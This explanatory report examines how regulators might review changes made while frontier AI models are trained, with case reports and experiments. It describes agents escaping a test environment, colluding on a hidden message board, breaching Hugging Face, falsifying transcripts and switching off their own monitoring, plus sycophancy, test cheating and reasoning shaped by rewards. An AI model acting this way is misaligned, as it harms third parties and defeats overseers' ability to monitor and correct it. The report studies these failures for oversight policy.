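# Regulator review of changes made while frontier AI models are trained and developed

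## How frontier models change during development, and what review means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Several laws identify these models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them in stages and make changes throughout, including to the training data, the rewards, the order of the stages, the filters around the finished product, and the jobs the model does inside the company. A development change is any such change to the model or the process that produces it, from the first training plan to the model's retirement. Regulator review means that a public authority examines some of these changes. People disagree about how many and which, and much of the disagreement depends on how companies make models in practice and how little of that work outsiders can see.

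### From plan to retirement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building a product around the model, release, and monitoring with updates. In practice the stages overlap and repeat. Most leading companies publish too little for an outsider to follow one model through every stage, so an open model makes a better guide. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, documents six models and their data, code, training logs and 380 saved intermediate versions. The largest model has about 380 billion parameters (also called weights), which are the numbers that training adjusts. It went through much the same stages as the most advanced models, though it is not quite one of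 them.

The first big training run uses most of the computing power, so the K2 Team made its main choices beforehand by training much smaller models and extrapolating from the results. These tests led the team to halve the amount of text it had planned for the large model to process between adjustments of its weights. A government would have little reason to care about that change, but it might care a good deal if a company tripled the size of a planned run or decided to include biological sequence data. Chip suppliers and power companies can see a large project coming, and satellite pictures can show how a data centre gets its electricity (Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*). These sources don't reveal what the company plans to train there.

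Then the developer gathers text, code, images and recordings, filters out what it does not want, and increasingly has existing models write new material. The K2 Team produced about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of such synthetic text for the first run alone. Typical changes at this stage are a new source, a stricter filter or a different mix. Website owners can detect when their pages are collected. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 notes that site owners can easily identify visits by the company's crawler, the program that copies public pages. A publisher that licenses an archive knows what it handed over, but neither the publisher nor a site owner can tell what the developer kept or how heavily it counted in the mix.

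In pre-training, the first large training run, the model learns broad language and knowledge by predicting the next token. The largest K2 model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and the team changed the data mix partway through. After 210,000 steps, it raised the share of web text, shifted the emphasis from raw source code to worked reasoning about code, and trained for another 240,000 steps. If a closed company made a change like this, outsiders would see hardly any recognisable trace of it.

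Training software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one moment in its training, throughout a run. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps. When the training loss (the measure of prediction error) jumped or a machine failed, the run went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued from there. Not counting short rewinds, this happened 40 times to the largest model. The team treats automatic restarts as routine and reserves the word "interventions" for deliberate human changes to a run's configuration, data or code. A regulator would need a similar distinction, because if developers had to report everything, a single new data mix would be hard to find among dozens of restarts. To save space, the team deleted most checkpoints during the run, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. An inspector who wants to compare a model before and after a change can only use the copies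 that still exist.

The K2 Team then added a middle stage, which it calls mid-training, and trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. This stage increased the length of text the model can handle from about 8,000 tokens to more than 500,000. It also introduced records of AI agents at work, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser. Outsiders would again know only what the developer chose to tell them.

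Post-training shapes a model's behaviour and skills through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model examples to imitate. Reinforcement learning has it attempt tasks, gives each attempt a score (the reward signal), and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of its largest model, for areas such as search and tool use. It merged them into one model in a few minutes, tested the result, and filled the remaining gaps with examples. All of post-training took 13.3 days. Recipes vary most in post-training. Long training left two of the smaller models prone to repetitive loops, so the team added a short extra stage to correct this. On the smallest model, the reinforcement-learning recipe for mathematics broke down, so the team alternated mathematics with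 coding.

Few outsiders could notice a new reward signal. Paid raters and outside testers can do their jobs without seeing the scoring rule. Raters see the answers they compare, and testers see the model versions a company gives them. At Anthropic, these can include versions with and without training against harmful requests.

Safeguards come partly from training and partly from software around the model, such as classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. Developers can change this software without changing the weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, share a single set of weights. The public gets Fable, which has filters against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and vetted users get Mythos, which has some of those filters relaxed. During training there was also a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Users quickly notice a new filter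 because requests that used to work stop working, but only someone who makes a forbidden request would notice that a filter had been removed.

Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, sometimes to help build the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the precautions taken with a model whose hacking ability had reached the "Critical" level on the company's own risk scale. OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints and monitored all use of the model with tools. It required alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, before any internal use, and restricted access for a period before staff could use the model widely as a coding agent. Customers could not have noticed if the company had quietly dropped one of these precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies internal use as an area where the public and policymakers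 know especially little.

Changes continue after a company releases a model and publishes its system card, the document that reports its safety tests. In the first month, OpenAI made six entries in the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card, one of which corrected health-test scores after a faulty set-up. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page links to an update of an earlier model's biology filters, which had blocked too many harmless requests. Users may see a model's behaviour change and have no way to tell why. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the launch announcement for a coding model, warned that the company might send some risky-looking requests to an older model, so answers can change without any change in the weights. Retirement is the only change that every user notices, and even then a model's outputs may remain in the training data of its successors.

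### The model, the process and the safety framework

Most of these changes alter the model itself or the filters around it, but a company can also change the process that produces the model. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that its staff had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results. Letting an existing model write the training code would be a similar change. The finished weights might be no different from those human engineers would have produced, and a before-and-after test might show no difference, but the people in charge would depend partly on an unreleased model's diagnosis of itself.

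Third, a company can change its safety framework, its written rules for assessing and limiting the severe risks of its models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Eight of the frameworks set conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for their own revision.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how quickly such a framework can change. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version, of September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. METR's comparison of December 2025 still used version 2.2. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 in February, and Anthropic's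 *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Such a revision changes no weights, but it can determine whether the next training run goes ahead. A reporting duty that covered only the weights would not cover the revision or the self-debugging model.

### Notice, disclosure, review and approval

Suppose a company decides, halfway through pre-training, to add a large collection of biological sequence data. The mildest form of outside involvement is notice, in which the company tells the regulator what it is adding and when. With disclosure, the company publishes those facts, so scientists, journalists and competitors can read them too. Review goes further, because the regulator examines the change. Its staff might ask why the company wants the data, read the testing plan, and compare checkpoints from before and after. If approval is required, the company cannot start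 training on the new data until the regulator consents.

Each step from notice to review to approval requires more of both the state and the company. For notice, the state needs little more than an inbox and someone to read it. For review, it needs biologists, engineers, computers and access to the checkpoints. Approval requires the same resources, and the regulator has to work quickly because expensive machines may sit idle while the company waits. The K2 Team's post-training took 13.3 days, so a regulator that took a month over one new reward signal would take more than twice as long as the entire stage.

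A confidential notice to the government can contain more detail than a public disclosure, though fewer people can check it. Belfield lists what companies could share before a training run begins, including its dates, its expected computing power, a description of the data, the capabilities the company expects and the security measures. Companies may not want to publish much of this, since rivals could use it to work out release dates and costs, and security details could help an attacker. Some critics allege that companies also worry that an honest description of the data might supply evidence for copyright suits. Belfield proposes splitting the information, with companies telling the public that their security meets their commitments and telling only the government how.

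Belfield responds to the complaint that all this is a burden by arguing that companies already hold the information, because nobody starts such an expensive run without a plan. That argument is persuasive for the plan, but less so for changes in the middle of a run, when engineers may be reacting to a problem that nobody foresaw and the paperwork does not yet exist.

Any such scheme also needs a trigger, the condition that makes a change subject to one of the four degrees. The trigger could be an amount of computing power, a type of data or a score on a test. Several laws use the term "substantial modification" but define it differently. The 2023 proposals for licensing frontier developers, including an option in Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), are at the approval end of the scale.

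### What legislatures and agencies do

In legislative oversight, a legislature passes laws that set standards and create duties, names the body that will enforce them, and approves the funding. It can later hold hearings, demand documents, and limit or withdraw the powers it has given. In executive oversight, a president, ministry or agency makes detailed rules, inspects, tests and issues orders.

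For the biological data, lawmakers might require companies to notify an agency of any "significant" change to a training set. The agency would decide whether to look further and what counts as "significant", and most of its power would come from defining that word. The legislature could write a tight definition itself, but it may be out of date by the next generation of models. If the legislature leaves the word open, officials decide how much scrutiny companies face, and a new administration can decide differently.

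### Secrecy and lack of understanding

The difficulty of seeing into all this is usually called opacity, and it covers two problems. One is secrecy, when the company knows what it changed but does not disclose it. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

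Even a legal duty to publish may reveal little. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written on an EU form, gives the quantity of text by ticking a box for more than 10 trillion tokens. The K2 Team could tick the same box for its largest model, with 15.1 trillion tokens in pre-training, and for its mid-sized ones, with about 22 trillion. Its change of data mix after 210,000 steps would not appear. OpenAI's summary also covers every later release of the same model. Some of this reticence is reasonable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes need to protect trade secrets.

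The other problem is that nobody, including the developer, can reliably tell what a change does to a model. According to the same report, the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood" and new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. The K2 Team kept no secrets about its training runs and had complete logs, but sudden jumps in the training loss still came with almost no warning. The team offers only a "likely reason" why the jumps persisted through most of the runs. A law can't make a company disclose an explanation it doesn't have, so notice and disclosure work mainly against secrecy. Reviewers face the same problem, and may read a new reward signal line by line without being able to predict how the model will behave after training on it.

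Any government that takes up the subject must decide which changes to review, at which stage, and to which of the four degrees. It must also decide whether lawmakers should settle those points in statutes or agencies should settle them in rules and orders. Finally, it must consider what review can achieve when a company can remake a model's behaviour in two weeks, mostly unseen by outsiders, without fully understanding the result.

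## Case reports of changes that went wrong

Developers have described several changes that went wrong, some at length, and outsiders investigated one of them. A regulator would ask the same questions about each case: what changed, who knew, how soon anyone fixed the problem, what the company told the public, and whether notice, review or approval could have caught it. The earliest cases concern chatbots already in public use, while the later ones happened during development.

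### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Researchers call this pattern sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the incident.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. For an update of this kind, OpenAI tries out many small adjustments to post-training separately, then combines them in a single model and tests it. The adjustments in this update were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and they included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each adjustment had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together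 they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody in the hands-on testing identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the positive results and launched the new version. It later called this the wrong decision.

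OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours, so they had fully withdrawn the update about five days after the first users got it. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its release notes gave little detail.

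A duty to notify the regulator would have done very little here, since OpenAI would have reported the update as routine and done so in good faith. An agency that approved updates based on their test scores would have approved this one. A reviewer might have caught the problem by reading the testers' comments, or by asking which test measured flattery and learning that none did, but only if the reviewer was interested in flattery. The safety tests that OpenAI could use to block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and an agency worried about bioweapons and cyberattacks might well have overlooked flattery too. The case is also a problem for any rule that triggers review based on the size of a change, because OpenAI itself concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch.

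### Grok's instructions

The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, went wrong twice in 2025 because of changes to its instructions. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the system prompt for Grok's replies on the social network X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change that broke its internal policies, and did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

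The behaviour stopped within a few hours. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining what had happened. xAI admitted that someone had got around its code review. Cheddar reported that the company promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that no employee could change them without review, and have a team on watch around the clock.

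Less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that supplied Grok with instructions. The update restored instructions that the company had dropped, and Grok began to produce what xAI later called "horrific behavior", including calling itself "MechaHitler". The faulty code was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off on X to repair it, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI apologised, removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

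The episode then affected a newer model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and answered with the "MechaHitler" meme. It also looked up what Musk or xAI had said when users asked for its opinion. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company corrected both faults by rewording the prompt.

Someone who evades the company's own review will not notify a regulator either. Requiring approval would have helped in May only if the software had blocked any edit without recorded consent. A regulator could reasonably demand such a lock and a log of every edit, and inspect both from time to time, without reading each new prompt. The July fault entered through code that fed the prompt, so people reading the published text might have found nothing wrong. A careful code review inside xAI was probably the best chance of stopping it, and an agency could hardly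 have acted as fast as the company, which took 16 hours.

### Reasoning text exposed to rewards

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers check this text for signs of cheating or deceit, usually with the help of another model. This method depends on the model having no incentive to censor its reasoning. If the program that assigns rewards receives the reasoning as well as the answer, training may teach the model to leave out whatever the program penalises while the bad behaviour continues. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning from affecting the rewards.

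Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error let the reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a training task) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited set of customers in April 2026. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and some science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test of secretly carrying out a side task, Mythos Preview had a 3.8% success rate on transcripts with long reasoning, up from about 0% for earlier models. It is unknown how much of that rise, if any, came from the error.

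This was at least the second accident of its kind at the company, as the AI safety group Redwood Research pointed out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood thinks that an inspector who looked at 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have found the larger error if told what to look for. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that a random 100 include no faulty one is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92^100). The same inspector would miss the smaller error more than 99% of the time.

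Redwood guesses that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours of work, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a fairly reliable way to catch faulty training tasks before use. One method is to change only the reasoning text and see whether the reward changes. Redwood is guessing at Anthropic's internal arrangements from outside and calls its estimates wild speculation. Even if they are ten times too low, the check would take little work compared with a frontier training run.

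OpenAI had made this mistake too, although Redwood praised it in the same piece for apparently avoiding it. The company later built a tool to detect the fault, ran it over past training and found that graders, the models that score other models' work, had read the reasoning during part of the training of several recent models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts. Redwood, which follows these matters closely, had formed the wrong impression from outside, and OpenAI could not have corrected it before it had the tool.

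OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings, which argued that the exposure had probably done little harm because graders gave similar scores with and without the reasoning, and because a measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's conduct had stayed fairly constant. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry. The rest comes from cases too rare to noticeably affect either measurement. For example, a model that admits to a power-seeking goal in one out of every 1,000 affected attempts, and gets a lower score only in those attempts, might learn to stop admitting to it. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%.

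To narrow that down, an outsider would need to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which the company treats as a commercial secret. A regulator that could demand this figure would be better placed than Redwood was. Redwood's voluntary review still improved what the public could read, because it got OpenAI to add answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication.

Requiring the two companies to notify a regulator would not have helped, because neither knew there was anything to report. Requiring approval would have helped only if the agency had examined the reward code itself. Review had a better chance of working here than in any of the other cases, because the fault was common enough to show up in a small sample and a reviewer could find it without predicting how the model would behave.

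### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May and June the company had begun reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not intend to release. The model mainly responsible for the breach was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

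OpenAI later reviewed one of the runs that contributed to this model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised contact between agents had become more common as training went on. Training had also reinforced some of the cheating. To measure the model's full ability in the cybersecurity test, OpenAI reduced its safeguards. The monitors that read agents' reasoning elsewhere in the company were not running on the test.

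Staff had several chances to notice. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents on the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a run of the test. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders who handled that incident still did not understand what the message board was or why it mattered.

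The agents were in contact again by 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to their own agents, and the company confirmed the connection on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first sighting. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July.

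Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. The investigators disagree slightly with OpenAI about the motive: OpenAI mainly emphasizes the agents' search for solutions to their test, while METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

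METR was unusually open about the limits of its access. OpenAI set the dates in scope, which left out the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR wrote that the text noted any removal important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some drafting decisions. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, so an inspector who works from a company's logs cannot assume that all of them are accurate.

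OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. Eight days later, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had published a seven-bullet update, as Fortune (2026) noted. OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August. Fifteen states jointly demanded information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released", but it was an internal model, so a rule covering only released models would not have applied to it.

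If OpenAI had notified a regulator of the training run in May, the notice would have described a research model with better persistence and teamwork, which sounds harmless. A report of the incidents would have been more useful, but the staff who would have had to send it on 27 June did not think the matter serious enough to stop the run. An incident-reporting duty would therefore need a trigger that leaves little to staff judgement, such as any unauthorised internet access by a model under test.

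An outside reviewer would have had a good chance of catching this problem, since asking which monitors were running on the test would have revealed that the reasoning monitors were not. OpenAI calculates that its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the breach to make its monitor better at spotting this sort of behaviour.

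Outside approval would have mattered most at the restart on 7 July. To get it, OpenAI would have had to explain what its agents had been doing since May, and someone might have asked the team that had watched them. Since the breach, OpenAI has written its own rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Under these rules, responders to the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

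California sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, which means conduct that harms a whole community. It seeks court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

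No court has ruled on the claims. The sightings in May and June support the state's argument that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, although the warnings are much easier to connect in hindsight. A lawsuit is also a slow form of review. California filed this one four months after the breach, so it could protect Hugging Face's systems only by changing how OpenAI runs later tests.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

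In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and switched monitoring off. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites this in his complaint, along with a later OpenAI research report which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

In this case, the agents themselves changed a safeguard. A law that requires developers to report the changes they make might not cover this, and a developer can't report a change it hasn't discovered. A reviewer could still have asked, before the company put the agents to work, whether they were able to alter the system that monitored them. The answer also matters for the precautions around GPT-6 Astra, because monitoring gives no protection while it is turned off.

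### The answers side by side

| Case | What changed | Who knew | How soon | What the public heard | Could notice, review or approval have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Mix of reward signals, including users' ratings | Some testers felt that something was off | About five days to full withdrawal | Nothing in advance; a short account within days, a longer one on 2 May | Review, if it included testers' comments; test scores alone favoured approval |
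| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Whoever made the edit | A few hours | An explanation after more than a day | Only with a lock that blocked unapproved edits |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that supplied instructions | xAI knew of the update, but apparently not its effect | 16 hours | An apology, an explanation and the new prompt | Perhaps a careful code review; too quick for an agency |
| Exposed reasoning, Anthropic | Reward code saw the reasoning in about 8% of episodes | Apparently nobody at the time | After it had affected three models | A disclosure in the April 2026 risk report | Review of a small random sample; notice impossible |
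| Exposed reasoning, OpenAI | Graders saw the reasoning in part of training | Apparently nobody at the time | After release, with a new detection tool | A post, with an outside review | Review of the reward code; notice impossible |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A more persistent, collaborative model; tests without reasoning monitors | An internal team in late May; on-call staff on 27 June | About eight weeks from first sighting | First notice on 21 July, technical report on 26 August | Incident notice with a fixed trigger, review of monitoring, or approval of the restart |
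| Weakened monitoring, October 2026 | Agents altered a safeguard | Apparently no employee at first | Unclear | OpenAI's own report in October | Review of what agents had permission to alter |

Notice would have worked poorly in most of these cases, because the company either did not know about the fault or did not think it important. The faults that users could see lasted between a few hours and five days, but the breach had been building for about eight weeks before OpenAI understood it, and the exposed reasoning continued from one model to the next. Outside review can therefore add the most where the public has no way to complain. If an agency spent its time on chatbot updates, users would mostly find the faults before it did.

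### The missing cases

These cases became known because a developer disclosed them or because someone outside the company suffered the effects. Cases that were never made public may be quite different. OpenAI found its exposed reasoning only after it built a tool to look for it, and a company that never builds such a tool would have no such finding to disclose. So a long list of published faults may be a sign that the developer is careful.

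There are certainly more cases than the ones above. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it wants developers to log them systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst. The figure of more than 80 is hard to interpret because the incidents differ in severity and nobody has published how many test runs had no loss of control.

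The same gap makes it hard to judge how much review would achieve. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, many of them bundles of smaller adjustments, and the number of adjustments that did no harm is unknown. If a company changed its rewards 1,000 times a year and five of those changes did harm, an inspector who examined 50 at random would most likely see none of the harmful ones. If 100 did harm, the inspector would see about five. A government deciding whether to hire inspectors would want to know which of these is closer to the truth, but it cannot learn this from case reports.

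Case reports are also weak evidence about causes. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update was an early assessment, in which several adjustments "may have played a part". To find out which one caused the problem, someone would have to retrain the model without a given adjustment and compare the two versions. OpenAI reran training to check how the exposed reasoning affected GPT-5.4 Instant, but did not do so for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

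## Experiments on what a reviewer can detect

OpenAI could name only a probable cause for GPT-4o's flattery, because it had changed several things at once. In an experiment, researchers make the change themselves and keep an unchanged copy of the model for comparison, so they can be much surer of the change's effects. They can also hide a change and see whether an auditor finds it. But these experiments use smaller models and much shorter training than the leading companies use.

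### Small changes with large effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also became toxic and harmful in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports a rate of harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts of about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

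*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the experiment, reports that the effect did not arise in the comparison groups, which used secure code or insecure code that the data presented as educational. An inspector who read only the answers would find security holes in both the harmful data and the harmless educational data.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it misaligned, but training it on the correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong advice about cars listed robbing a bank first.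 The subtly wrong answers, which an inspector would find harder to spot, caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

The OpenAI team also mixed good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When the researchers rewarded the model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, it grew more misaligned as training went on, even though a single-number reward carries much less information than a written example. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight, but they did not become malicious in general. This result comes closest to the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI found that training had reinforced some of its agents' cheating.

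Other researchers have since reproduced the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, when tested on 168 questions from outside those fields. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the open model Llama 3.3 70B went from 0% to 40.7% misaligned answers after fine-tuning on risky financial data.

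The exact rates should be treated with some caution. *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, describes models fine-tuned on harmless data expressing odd tastes. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of their coherent answers were still graded as misaligned, about the same as the 4.0% another group had found after training on deliberately misaligned code. The critique concludes that harmless data can cause misalignment too. The model grading the answers may also sometimes mark them as misaligned when they are only strange, but that could hardly explain a rate of 40.7%. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), changing only the format of the prompts in three datasets reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. A law that limited the rate of misaligned answers would therefore have to specify the test in great detail.

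The size of a change is a poor basis for deciding whether to review it. Six thousand examples are a tiny share of the trillions of tokens in a modern training run, and a rule based on the amount of data or computing power would miss them. Timing may be a better guide, and Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training. In their experiments, a repair of only 35 further training steps on correct code, with four examples in each step, reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) have since warned in *Conditional Misalignment* that common remedies can hide the problem so that it appears only with particular triggers. A model that passes a test after a repair may therefore still be misaligned.

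### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case in which reading the training data does not reveal such a change. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. They told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained another model, the student, on the numbers alone. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named the teacher's favourite with enthusiasm, even though there was no mention of any animal in the lists. Cloud's team called this subliminal learning.

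Students can also pick up more serious traits in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students that had trained only on numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of their attempts at a game. Students also became better at counting letters in this way. Their accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, but they always remained below the teacher's level.

According to earlier work described in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), most of the effect depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. An inspector who reads the numbers cannot tell which positions matter.

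The effect requires teacher and student to share a base model, the common starting point for their later training. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student based on the model Qwen learned from numbers written by the unrelated model OLMo, and chose cats in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2.0% for the untrained version. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues more broadly that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. If so, the effect is less of a concern for companies that retrain all the weights. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA explains the results with its models.

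A regulator who inspects only data could therefore approve a dataset that passes on a fault. Asking which model wrote the data, and whether it shares a base with the model in training, would help. These questions would come up often because companies use so much synthetic text. A record of the answers could take just one line per dataset. If a company later discovered that an older model had learned to cheat, the regulator could use the record to find which newer models had trained on its output.

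A model's weights may also show traits that are hidden in its training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* used the change in a student model's weights to identify the traits it had acquired, without access to the training data. This required the model from both before and after the change.

### What auditors find with different access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out the three levels of access that researchers usually distinguish. With black-box access, an auditor can question the model and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible token, and may allow the auditor to fine-tune the model. White-box access includes all the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Some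 definitions also include the training data and the code.

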